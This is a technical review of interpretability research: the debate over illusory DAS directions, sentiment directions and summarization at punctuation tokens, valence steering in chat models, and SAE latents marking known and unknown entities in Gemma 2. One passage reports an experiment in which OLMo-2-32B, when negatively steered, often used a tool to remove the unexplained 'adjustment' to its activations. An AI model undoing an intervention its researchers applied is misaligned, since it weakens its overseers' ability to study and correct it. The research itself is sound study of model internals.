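Their example is a network with three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values h = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Unit h₁ is disconnected, h₂ is dormant, and h₃ carries the input to the output. Now patch from x = 5 into x = 1 along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which leaves out h₃ entirely:

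- The original activation is (1, 0, 1), and its projection onto v is 1/√2.
- The other activation is (5, 0, 5), and its projection is 5/√2.
- The patch adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0), which gives (3, 2, 1).
- The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The network now behaves exactly as if its input were 5, but the patch did not change the unit that carries the input. The patch instead set h₂ to 2, although h₂ is 0 for every real input.

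DAS is prone to finding such directions because of the product it maximizes. When δ and g are at right angles, swapping the whole activation has no effect, but swapping only the component along the direction halfway between them has an effect equal to half the product of their lengths.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small. The model is given text in which Mary and John went to a store and John gave something to someone, and the correct answer is "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the two names, once in the hidden units of a feed-forward block that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and once in the residual stream. The block has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected. The table gives the fall in the logit difference, with the share of flipped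 answers in brackets.

| Location | Whole activation | DAS direction | DAS direction minus its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward units | −8% (0.0%) | 46.7% (4.2%) | 13.5% (0.2%) |
| Residual stream | 123.6% (54.8%) | 140.7% (74.8%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |

(On this scale, 100% brings the logit difference to zero, so it corresponds to 50% in the sentiment table.)

In the feed-forward units, swapping a single direction had a sizeable effect, even though swapping all 3,072 units did not shift the output in the intended way. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of the effect. Makelov and colleagues found an even stronger direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which makes it doubtful that the original direction reflects something the model learned. The residual stream passed the same checks. Makelov and colleagues argue that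 it is less prone to the problem because everything the model computes at a token has to pass through it, and they recommend running DAS there.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, and that a faithful direction will usually contain some of that variation, so removing the disconnected part is an unfair test. Geiger, one of the inventors of DAS, was also one of the sentiment project's two mentors, and the other mentor was on the opposite side of this dispute.

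The same three-unit network illustrates this. The direction (0, 0, 1) is faithful because h₃ carries the input. It splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the whole direction gives an output of 5, but patching along only the remainder gives 1.8, so the test would reject a direction that everyone agrees is faithful.

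However, the 1.8 comes from using the remainder at its reduced length. Directional patching requires a vector of length 1, and when the remainder is rescaled to that length, the patch gives 5 again. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling makes the discrepancy larger, but in this example it removes the discrepancy. The rescaled test also gives 5 for the illusory direction, so it can't distinguish the two directions here. This supports Wu and colleagues' general complaint about the test in the toy network, but not the 1.8. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in this network are artificial, because rotating the coordinates makes the illusory direction look like the faithful one, but they argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix components that do different jobs.

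The criticism of the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. The feed-forward direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% of them right, and Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find anything. They also point out that the relative change in the logit difference can be large even when the output barely changes. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that consistently removes half of the logit difference matters, and three like it would reverse the answer.

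In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues changed facts that GPT-2 XL recalled, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction fitted to one pair may only force one particular answer.

The two groups almost entirely agree about the data. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, DAS flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward units. They dispute whether the weak feed-forward result is an illusion or a failed search. Either way, a residual stream direction that flips most answers is a much better candidate for something the model uses than a feed-forward direction that flips few.

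### Which sentiment results the objection affects

All the sentiment directions come from the residual stream, where the objection is weakest. The objection is also weak for the directions found by PCA, K-means, the mean difference and logistic regression, because these methods use no information about the later layers and could include a useful dormant part only by accident. The Treebank shifts of 18% to 31% from these directions, compared with 0.1% for a random direction, are therefore solid evidence that the model uses something along this axis.

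The additional effect of DAS is less well established. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS may overfit or produce unnatural activations, citing an earlier version of Makelov and colleagues' argument. The transfer to the Treebank is good evidence against overfitting, but it doesn't exclude a dormant pathway, because the suspect direction in GPT-2 small also kept its effect on sentences with new names, objects and wording.

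A change in output under ablation isn't conclusive either. In the three-unit network with x = 1, removing the component along v gives (0.5, −0.5, 1) and changes the output from 1 to 0, even though v leaves out the unit that carries the input. The same caution applies to the Treebank ablations with DAS directions in the next section.

In GPT-2 small, Tigges and colleagues patched the components responsible for the toy task at the adjective and verb. Patching them along the sentiment direction alone flipped 58.3% of answers, while patching them along all directions flipped 97%. This is reassuring, because one would expect a direction that carries part of a real signal to have less effect than the whole activation. In the suspect feed-forward case, the single direction had more effect. A similar comparison for the 460 Treebank pairs would help show how much of the 53.5% reflects the model's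 normal computation. Without it, 53.5% is best treated as an upper estimate.

### Interventions on valence in newer models

Two 2026 studies ran related interventions on chat models. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested whether good and bad news affect the output through the same layers in Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B. It used 100 prompt pairs for each kind of news, with each pair containing a prompt with the news and a neutral version. For example, the user says they were accepted into a PhD programme or rejected from one, while the neutral version only mentions an email about it. The score is the average log-probability of words such as "congratulations" minus that of words such as "okay", "noted" and "sorry". Most words in the second group are neutral, so the score measures how warm the reply is more than whether it is positive or negative.

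Relative to the neutral prompt, good news raised the score and bad news lowered it in 69%, 80% and 85% of cases in the three models. Venkatesh compares these rates with a chance level of 50%, but if each condition had an independent 50% chance of being met, both would be met only 25% of the time, so the result is stronger than the comparison implies. The result concerns the models' outputs and provides little evidence about their internal representations.

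Venkatesh then patched activations from the emotional prompts into the neutral ones, layer by layer. The effect of bad news peaked 14–27% of the way through the network, and the effect of good news peaked at 53–66%. Venkatesh concludes that the two are not opposite ends of one axis, but this inference is shaky. Replacing the residual stream at every token would reproduce the emotional run exactly at any layer, so the peaks must come from swaps at single tokens. Their depth then depends on when attention moves information between tokens and on how well the words of the two prompts line up. Some paired prompts don't even share a topic. In one illustrated pair, one prompt is about regained weight and the other is about a hiking trail.

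The steering results fit a single axis better. Venkatesh took the mean difference between good-news and neutral activations and added it to the activations for 50 neutral prompts. At a strength of +10, the score rose for 100%, 100% and 92% of the prompts in the three models, and at −10 it fell for 70%, 82% and 84%. The same direction could therefore raise or lower the score, although Venkatesh reports no comparison with random directions. The direction fitted to bad news had a weak effect in the Qwen models and the opposite of the expected effect in Llama. This may be because Venkatesh took it from the last token at an early layer, before information about the bad news had reached that token.

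In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) used much better controls. They built a valence direction for each of seven models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They took the mean difference between passages describing four pleasant states, such as relief, and four unpleasant ones, such as dread, then removed the ten main directions of variation in neutral text. They didn't optimize the direction for any effect on the output, so the objection to DAS mostly doesn't apply to it.

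In each session, a model wrote about two places with meaningless names such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each, and then chose one to continue in. The researchers steered it during the turns about one zone and switched the steering off before the choice. Positive steering made the model more likely to choose that zone. But it also made the descriptions more cheerful, so the model could have been responding to what it had written.

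To rule this out, Berg and Kaiser had the model write all the descriptions without steering. They then fed the same text back and steered only while the model processed the passages about one zone. The words were identical in every condition, and only the KV cache (the stored results that attention reads from earlier tokens) differed. The model's preference for the steered zone still rose with the strength of positive steering and fell with negative steering. This effect was robust in five of the seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

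Random directions of the same size had much smaller effects, centred near zero. Directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow are a stricter control because they represent meaningful concepts. In the five models with a clear valence effect, these directions had smaller effects than valence did, although some of them shifted the choice the same way whether the researchers added or subtracted them. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed in every model that had shown it, so the steering wasn't just making one name more likely. Averaged over both questions, the valence direction had a larger effect than the strongest of 24 random directions in all seven models.

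The effect doesn't seem to depend on whose experience the text describes. In three models, the researchers rewrote the passages as visits by someone named Maya. Steering during her visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99. The models appear to store valence as a quality of the zone.

In another experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2-32B a tool for removing an unexplained "adjustment". The model used the tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering and 21% at half strength, compared with 4–5% under positive steering and 7% under random directions. This is weaker evidence about hidden activations, because the model could read the gloomy text it had written while steered. The model showed little sign of seeking positive steering. It applied the adjustment to itself in 13.5% of conversations after full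 positive steering and 10% after no steering, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

They also repeated the zone experiment on OLMo-2-32B at successive stages of training. Hidden valence had almost no influence on choice in the base model and only a small influence after training on example answers. The influence appeared mainly during direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Yet the valence directions fitted at the different stages were almost identical, with cosines close to 1. The base model already had the direction, and later training changed how the model used it.

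## Sentiment information stored at commas, periods and names

To continue the toy reviews correctly, the models have to move sentiment from the adjective and verb to the end of the prompt, where they predict the next word. Tigges and colleagues found that some attention heads at the last token read sentiment directly from those two words. But the models also gather sentiment at tokens that have none of their own, such as commas, periods and names, and later tokens read it from there. The researchers call this the summarization motif.

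A likely reason is that a token's activation can only reflect the text up to that point. In "John hates parties," the activation at "hates" can't reflect what John hates, because "parties" comes later. The comma is the first token after the complete phrase. If the model combines the phrase's information there, it can retrieve that information from one place when processing later tokens. BERT, an earlier language model from Google, has a special token for gathering information about a whole text. GPT-2 and Pythia have no such token, so they must have learned to use ordinary ones.

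### The nine-head circuit in GPT-2 small

To trace the circuit for the toy reviews, the researchers used path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another. They began with the heads that had the largest effect on the output and worked backwards. A label such as 7.1 means head 1 in layer 7. They found nine heads that carry out the task in three steps:

1. The model identifies the sentiment of the adjective and the verb.
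2. Heads 7.1 and 7.5, and more weakly 6.4, copy this sentiment to the second "movie", in "Conclusion: This movie is".
3. Six later heads bring the sentiment to the final "is". Heads 8.5 and 9.10 read it mainly from "movie", heads 10.1, 10.4 and 11.9 read it from the adjective and verb, and head 9.2 reads from both places.

To test whether later heads use what heads 7.1 and 7.5 write at "movie", the researchers patched their outputs only along the paths through heads 8.5 and 9.2. This shifted the logit difference by 7% for head 7.1 and 4% for head 7.5. These effects are small, so most of the sentiment probably reaches the end of such a short prompt directly. It is also fairly natural for a model to attach a film's quality to the word "movie", and more surprising for it to store sentiment at a comma.

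The circuit depends heavily on the sentiment direction. Patching the circuit along that direction alone reduced the logit difference by 54.8% and gave a flip rate of 58.3%, compared with 75% and 97% for patching it along all directions. The single direction therefore produced almost three quarters of the full reduction in logit difference.

Tigges and colleagues looked almost exclusively at attention heads, and they say they probably missed some of the circuitry. Feed-forward blocks may also help compute what the model stores at these tokens.

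### Two-person stories in Pythia-2.8b

Each toy review expresses only one opinion. For a harder task, the researchers wrote stories about two people with opposite tastes. In one, Carl hates parties and avoids them, but "Jack loves parties, and joins them whenever possible." Both then receive an invitation to a gala, and the prompt ends after "Jack feels very".

The model should give "excited" a higher probability than "nervous", or the reverse if the last sentence is about Carl. Every story has one person who loves parties and one who hates them, so the overall tone doesn't help. The model has to connect each preference with the right name. Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model found that could do this.

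In this model, sentiment information moves from a comma to the last token in two steps. Heads at the repeated name ("Jack" in "Jack feels very") and at "feels" read mainly from the comma after "Jack loves parties". The five most important heads at the last token then read mainly from the repeated name or from "feels". The researchers did not fully work out how the preference gets to the comma.

They then measured how much of the effect passes through punctuation. An attention head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, one from each token it attends to. The value vectors carry information from the tokens, and the weights, called the attention pattern, determine how much each vector contributes. The researchers replaced value vectors with those from a story in which the two people's preferences were reversed, but kept the attention pattern fixed.

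If the attention weights were not frozen, the model could stop attending to the altered commas. Suppose a head gives the comma a weight of 0.6 and "loves" a weight of 0.4, and each has a value of 1 in favour of "excited", so the output is 1. Changing the comma's value to −1 gives 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2. If the weights could also change to 0.1 and 0.9, the output would be 0.8, and the comma would look unimportant even though it had supplied most of the original signal.

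In Pythia-2.8b, patching the phrases, including their punctuation, changed the logit difference by −75%. Patching the phrases while keeping the original values at the punctuation changed it by −38%, and patching the punctuation alone changed it by −37%. About half of the effect therefore passed through the punctuation. The 2023 paper attributes the −37% to the two commas alone, but the 2024 revision describes patching two commas and two periods, so the figure may not be specific to commas.

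The revision repeated the experiment in six other models. The last column below is the effect of the punctuation divided by the effect of the full patch.

| Model | Full patch | Phrases only | Punctuation only | Punctuation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | −75% | −38% | −37% | 49% |
| Pythia-6.9b | −152% | −46% | −68% | 45% |
| Mistral-7b | −155% | −16% | −100% | 65% |
| Gemma-2b | −152% | −68% | −42% | 28% |
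| Gemma-7b | −120% | −42% | −52% | 43% |
| Qwen-1.8b | −181% | −71% | −72% | 40% |
| Qwen-7b | −145% | −32% | −36% | 25% |

Punctuation matters in all seven models, but its share ranges from 25% to 65%, so "half" does not hold for every model. In the six added models, the effects of the two partial patches add up to less than the effect of the full patch, and in Qwen-7b to less than half of it. Some of the preference may be carried by other tokens, such as "joins" or the repeated name, or the two routes may reinforce each other.

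Reading sentiment from punctuation also seems partly separate from reading it from the original words. When the researchers patched the commas and the phrases separately in Pythia-2.8b, some heads responded mainly to the commas and others mainly to the phrases, with some overlap.

### The effect of distance

The researchers next inserted irrelevant text after each preference, such as "He has a red hat and wears it everywhere". In this version, each preference was a short sentence ending in a period, such as "John loves parties." They divided the effect of patching these periods by the effect of patching the words before them:

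| Irrelevant tokens | Ratio of period effect to phrase effect | Periods' share of the two effects combined |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 39% |
| 18 | 0.92 | 48% |
| 22 | 1.15 | 53% |

With 22 irrelevant tokens, the periods had 15% more effect than the phrases. Tigges and colleagues suggest that summarization may become more important as models handle longer texts. The trend is clear within this experiment, but 22 tokens is only about a sentence, so the result is weak evidence about long documents. The ratio could also rise because the phrases lose influence with distance, even if the periods have no more effect than before.

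With no added text, the ratio is only 0.29, whereas punctuation and phrases had almost equal effects in the original stories. Those stories had longer sentences, with both a comma and a period for each person. How much punctuation matters therefore depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the model.

### Removing sentiment at commas in real reviews

To test the motif on natural text, the researchers returned to the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They added "Review Sentiment:" to each review and kept the examples that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then ablated the sentiment direction found with DAS in every layer, first at every token and then only at commas, by replacing each activation's component along that direction with the average component. In a further test, they replaced the whole activation at each comma with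 the average comma activation.

| What the researchers removed | Change in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions, all tokens | under 1% | over 99% |
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | −71% | 62% |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | −18% | 82% |
| Whole activation, commas only | −17% | 81% |

The abstract of the 2023 paper gives these results as shares of above-chance accuracy. Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy, so the model's original accuracy of 100% is 50 points above chance. Removing the direction everywhere lowers accuracy by 38 points, which is 76% of those 50 points. Removing it only at commas lowers accuracy by 18 points, which is 36%. The loss from commas alone is therefore 47% of the total loss (18/38), which the abstract describes as "nearly half".

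Measured by logit difference, the comma ablation has only 18/71, or 25%, of the effect of the full ablation, which suggests a smaller role for commas. Accuracy changes only when an answer changes, so a modest shift in logit difference can lower accuracy a lot if many examples were close calls, and a much larger shift can't lower it much further once it is near chance. "A quarter to a half" is a fairer summary of the comma ablation's share of the effect than "nearly half".

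Chance accuracy may also not be exactly 50%. If the filtering left more positive reviews than negative ones, a model that always answered "Positive" would score above 50%, and the ablation would have removed more than 76% of the above-chance accuracy. Tigges and colleagues avoided this problem in a test on longer Internet Movie Database reviews by selecting 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly. Ablating the sentiment direction at every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 57%, removing 86% of the above-chance accuracy. They did not test commas separately on these reviews.

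DAS may find directions the model doesn't normally use. That possibility affects the 62% figure but matters much less for commas, because replacing the whole comma activation, which doesn't involve DAS, did almost the same damage as removing the sentiment direction there. The similar damage also suggests that nearly everything the model uses from commas in this task lies along the sentiment direction.

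Ablating other neutral words, such as "the" or "and", would be a useful further control. Any token that follows an opinion might carry some sentiment, and the four ablations don't show that commas carry more than other neutral words do. The results also don't cover reviews without commas or reviews that the model got wrong, because the filtering removed them.

### Later tests of the motif

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found a similar pattern for true and false statements. They asked LLaMA-2-13B whether statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" were true. They patched in activations from the true version, with "Toronto", at one token and one layer at a time. The answer changed when they patched the city name, the end of the statement or the end of the prompt. They inferred that the model stores a statement's truth at its end, over both the last word and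 the period. The period was the better place to look for it, because activations at the last word sometimes varied mainly with which country the statement named. They also noted that the largest LLaMA model summarizes this way more in some contexts than in others.

Two later studies tested punctuation in logic puzzles. In *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, Chauhan and Geiger (2024) found that GPT-2 small gathers information about rules and sentences at periods. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) extended this work to DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma 2 2B. They fine-tuned all three models on puzzles like "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set activations to zero, one layer at a time, at either the periods and question mark or all the other tokens.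 The model needs the punctuation if accuracy collapses when the punctuation is zeroed, and the punctuation contains enough information to answer if accuracy stays high when the other tokens are zeroed.

In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of 12 layers, compared with only one layer in DeepSeek and none in Gemma. Even the GPT-2 result is weaker evidence for summarization than it seems, because the question mark alone was sufficient in the last five layers. The question mark comes at or near the end of the prompt, where the model has to assemble its answer anyway.

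Chauhan and colleagues ran a better test by swapping activations at the first period. They replaced the activation at the period after "Dave is nice" with the one from the period after "Ben is purple", then asked "Is Ben purple?" In DeepSeek, the share of answers that matched the swapped-in sentence jumped from just over 20% to about 60% at layer 4, then fell back. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap had little effect in Gemma. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, swapping the words of the first sentence lost much of its effect at the same layer, as expected if the information had moved to the period by then.

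Chauhan and colleagues speculate that models with shorter context windows (the maximum length of text they can process) rely more on punctuation, which is roughly the opposite of what the sentiment researchers expected. The paper's results don't fit this speculation well either, because DeepSeek relied on punctuation more than Gemma despite having a longer listed window (16,000 tokens versus 8,000). The puzzles are also very different from sentiment tasks, and an earlier Gemma model did use punctuation in the party stories, so the weak result in Gemma 2 may be specific to logic.

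Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model from Anthropic, also stores information at punctuation. For example, when it writes rhyming verse, it represents candidate rhymes for the next line at the line break before that line.

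## Finding features that mark known and unknown entities in Gemma 2

The sentiment researchers could label film reviews as favourable or not by reading them, but Ferrando and colleagues had to question Gemma 2 about thousands of entities, such as films, to find out which ones it knew. Only then could they look for a signal that the model recognises an entity.

### Labelling entities by what the model recalls

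The researchers took 34,734 entities and their attributes from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

| Type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Movies | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, year, genre |

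The model completed sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and the researchers compared its answers with Wikidata, allowing for small differences in spelling. They called an entity known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got none right. They discarded entities with exactly one correct attribute, which separates the two groups more clearly but also makes the task easier, because a detector would probably make most of its mistakes on borderline cases. They put 50% of the entities in a training set for finding latents, 10% in a validation set and 40% in a test set.

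Ferrando and colleagues concede that some labels are wrong. The model might guess attributes of an entity it doesn't know, or know an entity but not the particular attributes in the list. Guessing is probably easier for some types of entity than for others. A city's name often reveals its country, and the model has six chances to get two answers right for a movie but only three for a player. Random labelling errors would mostly make a good latent look worse than it is. Guesses based on the name are a bigger problem, because they would favour latents that respond to how a name looks.

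### From activations to separation scores

The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name ("Men" in "12 Angry Men"), since earlier attention heads gather information about the whole name there. They then passed these activations through Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 2 models. For an activation x, such an SAE computes

a(x) = JumpReLU_θ(x W_enc + b_enc)

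SAE(x) = a(x) W_dec + b_dec

Here W_enc and b_enc are the encoder's weights and constants, each row of W_dec is one latent's direction, and b_dec is the decoder's constant vector. JumpReLU applies the learned threshold θ. With θ = 2, a score of 1.9 becomes 0 and a score of 2.1 stays 2.1.

A latent fires on an entity if its value is above zero. Its separation score for known entities is

s_known = (share of known entities on which it fires) − (share of unknown entities on which it fires)

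and its score for unknown entities, s_unknown, is the same number with the opposite sign. A perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one 0. The score counts only whether a latent fires, and ignores how strongly.

Each latent gets a separate score for players, movies, cities and songs. Ferrando and colleagues ranked latents by the lowest of the four. If l is the layer, j the latent and t the entity type, their choice is

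known-entity latent = the (l, j) with the largest value of min over t of s_known

and they chose the unknown-entity latent in the same way, using s_unknown. An example with invented numbers shows why they used the minimum:

| Entity type | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 96% − 2% = 0.94 | 70% − 8% = 0.62 |
| Movies | 93% − 3% = 0.90 | 68% − 10% = 0.58 |
| Cities | 41% − 37% = 0.04 | 75% − 10% = 0.65 |
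| Songs | 95% − 3% = 0.92 | 66% − 7% = 0.59 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Minimum | 0.04 | 0.58 |

Latent A has the better average, but it carries almost no information about whether the model knows a city. It might detect celebrities and entertainment. Latent B is worse on three of the four entity types but works on all of them, so it is the better candidate for a general recognition signal. The researchers also excluded any latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, because such a latent would respond to much more than entities.

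### What the selected latents respond to

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, separation scores rose through the early layers for all four entity types, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The best worst-case score across the types followed a similar path. Ferrando and colleagues infer that early layers contain weaker latents specialized for one entity type, and that more general ones appear in the middle layers. They found the same pattern in Gemma 2 9B.

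The two top-scoring latents in the 2B model come from the plateau after the peak. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) identify them as latent 7957 at layer 13, for known entities, and latent 11898 at layer 15, for unknown ones. Che and Li also tested both latents in the chat version of the model, on 800 entities from the original test set. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random entity from the target group above a random entity from the other group, so guessing gives 0.5. The known-entity latent reached 0.874 and the unknown-entity latent 0.745.

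Both latents clearly carry information about entities that were not used to select them. But Ferrando and colleagues say that the best latents fire "almost exclusively" on one group, which is too strong for a latent that ranks about a quarter of pairs wrongly. Part of the error may come from testing the chat model with labels based on what the base model could recall.

The published examples cover all four types. The known-entity latent fires on "LeBron James", "San Francisco", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity latent fires on "Wilson Brown" (a non-existent player), "Anthon", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also show activations on sentences about companies, landmarks, scientists and fantasy kingdoms, which they did not use to select the latents. They give no firing rates for these sentences, so the examples show that the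 latents can respond to other types but not how reliably.

A better test used 283 songs released after August 2024, which the researchers took as the models' knowledge cutoff. The models should know nothing about these songs. The last column below is calculated from the other two and gives the smallest possible share of titles on which neither latent fired.

| Model | Known latent fires | Unknown latent fires | Neither fires |
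|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | at least 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | at least 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 76% | at least 10.6% |

In all three models, the unknown-entity latent fired much more often than the known-entity latent, as predicted, but it still missed nearly half of the songs in the Gemma models. Some misses may not be failures of the latent, because new songs often reuse old titles or everyday phrases, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may have appeared in the training data. The same figures for obscure songs from before the cutoff would help show whether being new makes any difference beyond being unfamiliar.

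The Llama row comes from a replication with Llama Scope, a separate collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The best and most general latents were again in the middle layers. This is good evidence that the result isn't peculiar to Gemma or to one set of SAEs. But the Llama unknown-entity latent seems less specific. It fired on 2.6% of tokens in ordinary web text, compared with 0.5% for the one in Gemma 2 2B, so its higher rate on new songs may partly be because it fires more often in general.

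### Two latents and one possible axis

The sentiment researchers described one axis running from positive to negative words. Ferrando and colleagues instead found two latents, each with its own direction, at different layers. An entity can activate one of them or neither, and many of the new songs activated neither.

The separate latents for known and unknown entities could come from a single familiarity axis in Gemma rather than two directions. A JumpReLU latent is either zero or positive, so one latent cannot represent both ends of an axis. An SAE would probably split such an axis into two latents pointing in opposite directions, and names near the middle would activate neither. The angle between the two latents' directions would help distinguish the possibilities, since opposite ends of one axis should have a cosine near −1, but Ferrando and colleagues don't report it.

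Che and Li also constructed a single direction by taking the mean difference between known and unknown entities at layer 15, the same method that gave one of the sentiment directions. The next section covers how this direction and the two latents affect Gemma's answers, and those effects determine which better describes what the model uses.

### Frequent names, misspellings and invented words

A latent that separates known from unknown entities might be responding to something else that differs between the groups, most obviously how often a name appears in the training data. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used monthly Wikipedia page views as a proxy for this frequency in its study of Llama 3 8B. Correct recall accounted for 5% of cases among the least viewed subjects and 52% among the most viewed, so a latent that only tracked fame would get a good separation score.

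Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the latents respond to how predictable a token is. "James" after "LeBron", for example, is easier to predict than the last token of an obscure name. On web text, the correlation between a latent's activation and the probability the model had given the current token was 0.067 for the known-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B and almost exactly zero for the unknown-entity latent. They call these correlations negligible.

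The known-entity latent's correlation of 0.067 with token probability is low, but it doesn't rule out a link with predictability. The latent fires on only 0.6% of tokens, and a variable that is nearly always zero can't correlate strongly with much. If the latent were simply on or off, the correlation would be √(0.006 × 0.994), or about 0.077, times the difference in average probability between the tokens where it fires and the rest, measured in standard deviations. A correlation of 0.067 would then mean a difference of almost 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. This is only a rough guide, because the latent's real values vary. The near-zero correlation for the unknown-entity latent is stronger evidence against such a link. Predictability also explains little about when either latent fires, because many predictable tokens activate neither.

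Che and Li asked the model about 500 entities, using both a common name and a rare alias for each, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". With the common name, the model answered correctly 11.2 percentage points more often, and the known-entity latent was more active. The facts stored in the model were the same in both cases, so the latent must depend partly on the name, not only on how much the model has learned about the entity. The latent's higher activity did not cause the better recall in this test. When Che and Li copied only the latent's value from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt, accuracy barely changed (−0.2 points), while copying the whole activation at that token raised it by 10.6 points.

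Misspellings may also trigger the unknown-entity latent. One published example of it firing is "Michael Joordan", which most readers would recognize as the basketball player. "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine" are also slightly altered versions of famous titles. If Gemma could still answer questions about "Michael Joordan", which would be easy to test, the latent would be responding to the spelling and not to a lack of knowledge. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) gives some reason to suspect this. It found neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that were specific to individual entities and still responded to typos, acronyms and names in other languages, so at least one model can identify an entity from a misspelled name.

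Many of the other examples sound invented, such as the grove of Elthalas, King Zephyrion and Quixium alloy, and a detector for fantasy names would fire on all of these. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about 50 non-existent things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. One Gemma Scope latent at layer 22 fired on 88% of the fakes and none of the real entities. But the length of the entity token's input vector, which is fixed before the first layer, separated the two groups with 83% accuracy, so much of the difference was available from the tokens alone.

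Ferrando and colleagues calculated the separation scores from Wikidata entities, which are real and, apart from occasional errors, correctly spelled. Misspellings and invented names therefore cannot explain the scores, and the unknown-entity latent must activate on many real but obscure names. Such names may still look unusual, for example because the tokenizer breaks them into more pieces.

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) separated these possibilities more carefully in four Polish models. For each of four entity types, it used 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 plausible inventions. Its detectors measured how concentrated the activity in a feed-forward block was, without using SAEs. They distinguished famous names from obscure real ones (AUROC 0.96 to 1.00) about as well as from invented ones (0.95 to 1.00). Using the number of tokens in a name as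 the predictor gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.68 for athletes and about 0.5 for writers and musicians. Invented spellings and name length therefore explain little of the signal in these models. The signal could still reflect fame, because the famous names are also the frequent ones.

These tests show that the Gemma latents are better described as marking whether the model recognizes a name than whether it knows facts about the entity. Recognition and factual knowledge usually occur together, because names that appear often in training data tend to appear alongside facts. A later section discusses cases where the model has one without the other.

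### Searching a very large dictionary

One of the layer 15 latents is numbered 11898, so that layer's dictionary has at least about that many latents. If the other layers' dictionaries are about as large, the researchers picked their two latents from more than 300,000 candidates. Among that many, some will fit almost any labels by chance. Brzezinka measured a milder version of this problem, choosing among only 32 to 60 layers. He repeatedly shuffled his labels and picked the best layer each time. In the luckiest 5% of shuffles, the best layer's AUROC reached about 0.70 to 0.74.

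The Gemma latents are unlikely to have scored well by chance. They still worked on the held-out test entities, and the minimum rule requires a latent to score well on all four entity types. If a useless latent had a 1% chance of a high score on each type, and the four chances were independent, it would pass all four about once in 100 million tries. But the minimum rule does not rule out a confound that affects every type, such as fame, because it would raise all four scores together.

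A second doubt is whether the dictionary's entries correspond to anything in the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of SAE, including the JumpReLU type used in Gemma Scope, recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all from the most common. Yet these SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, so a good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right directions.

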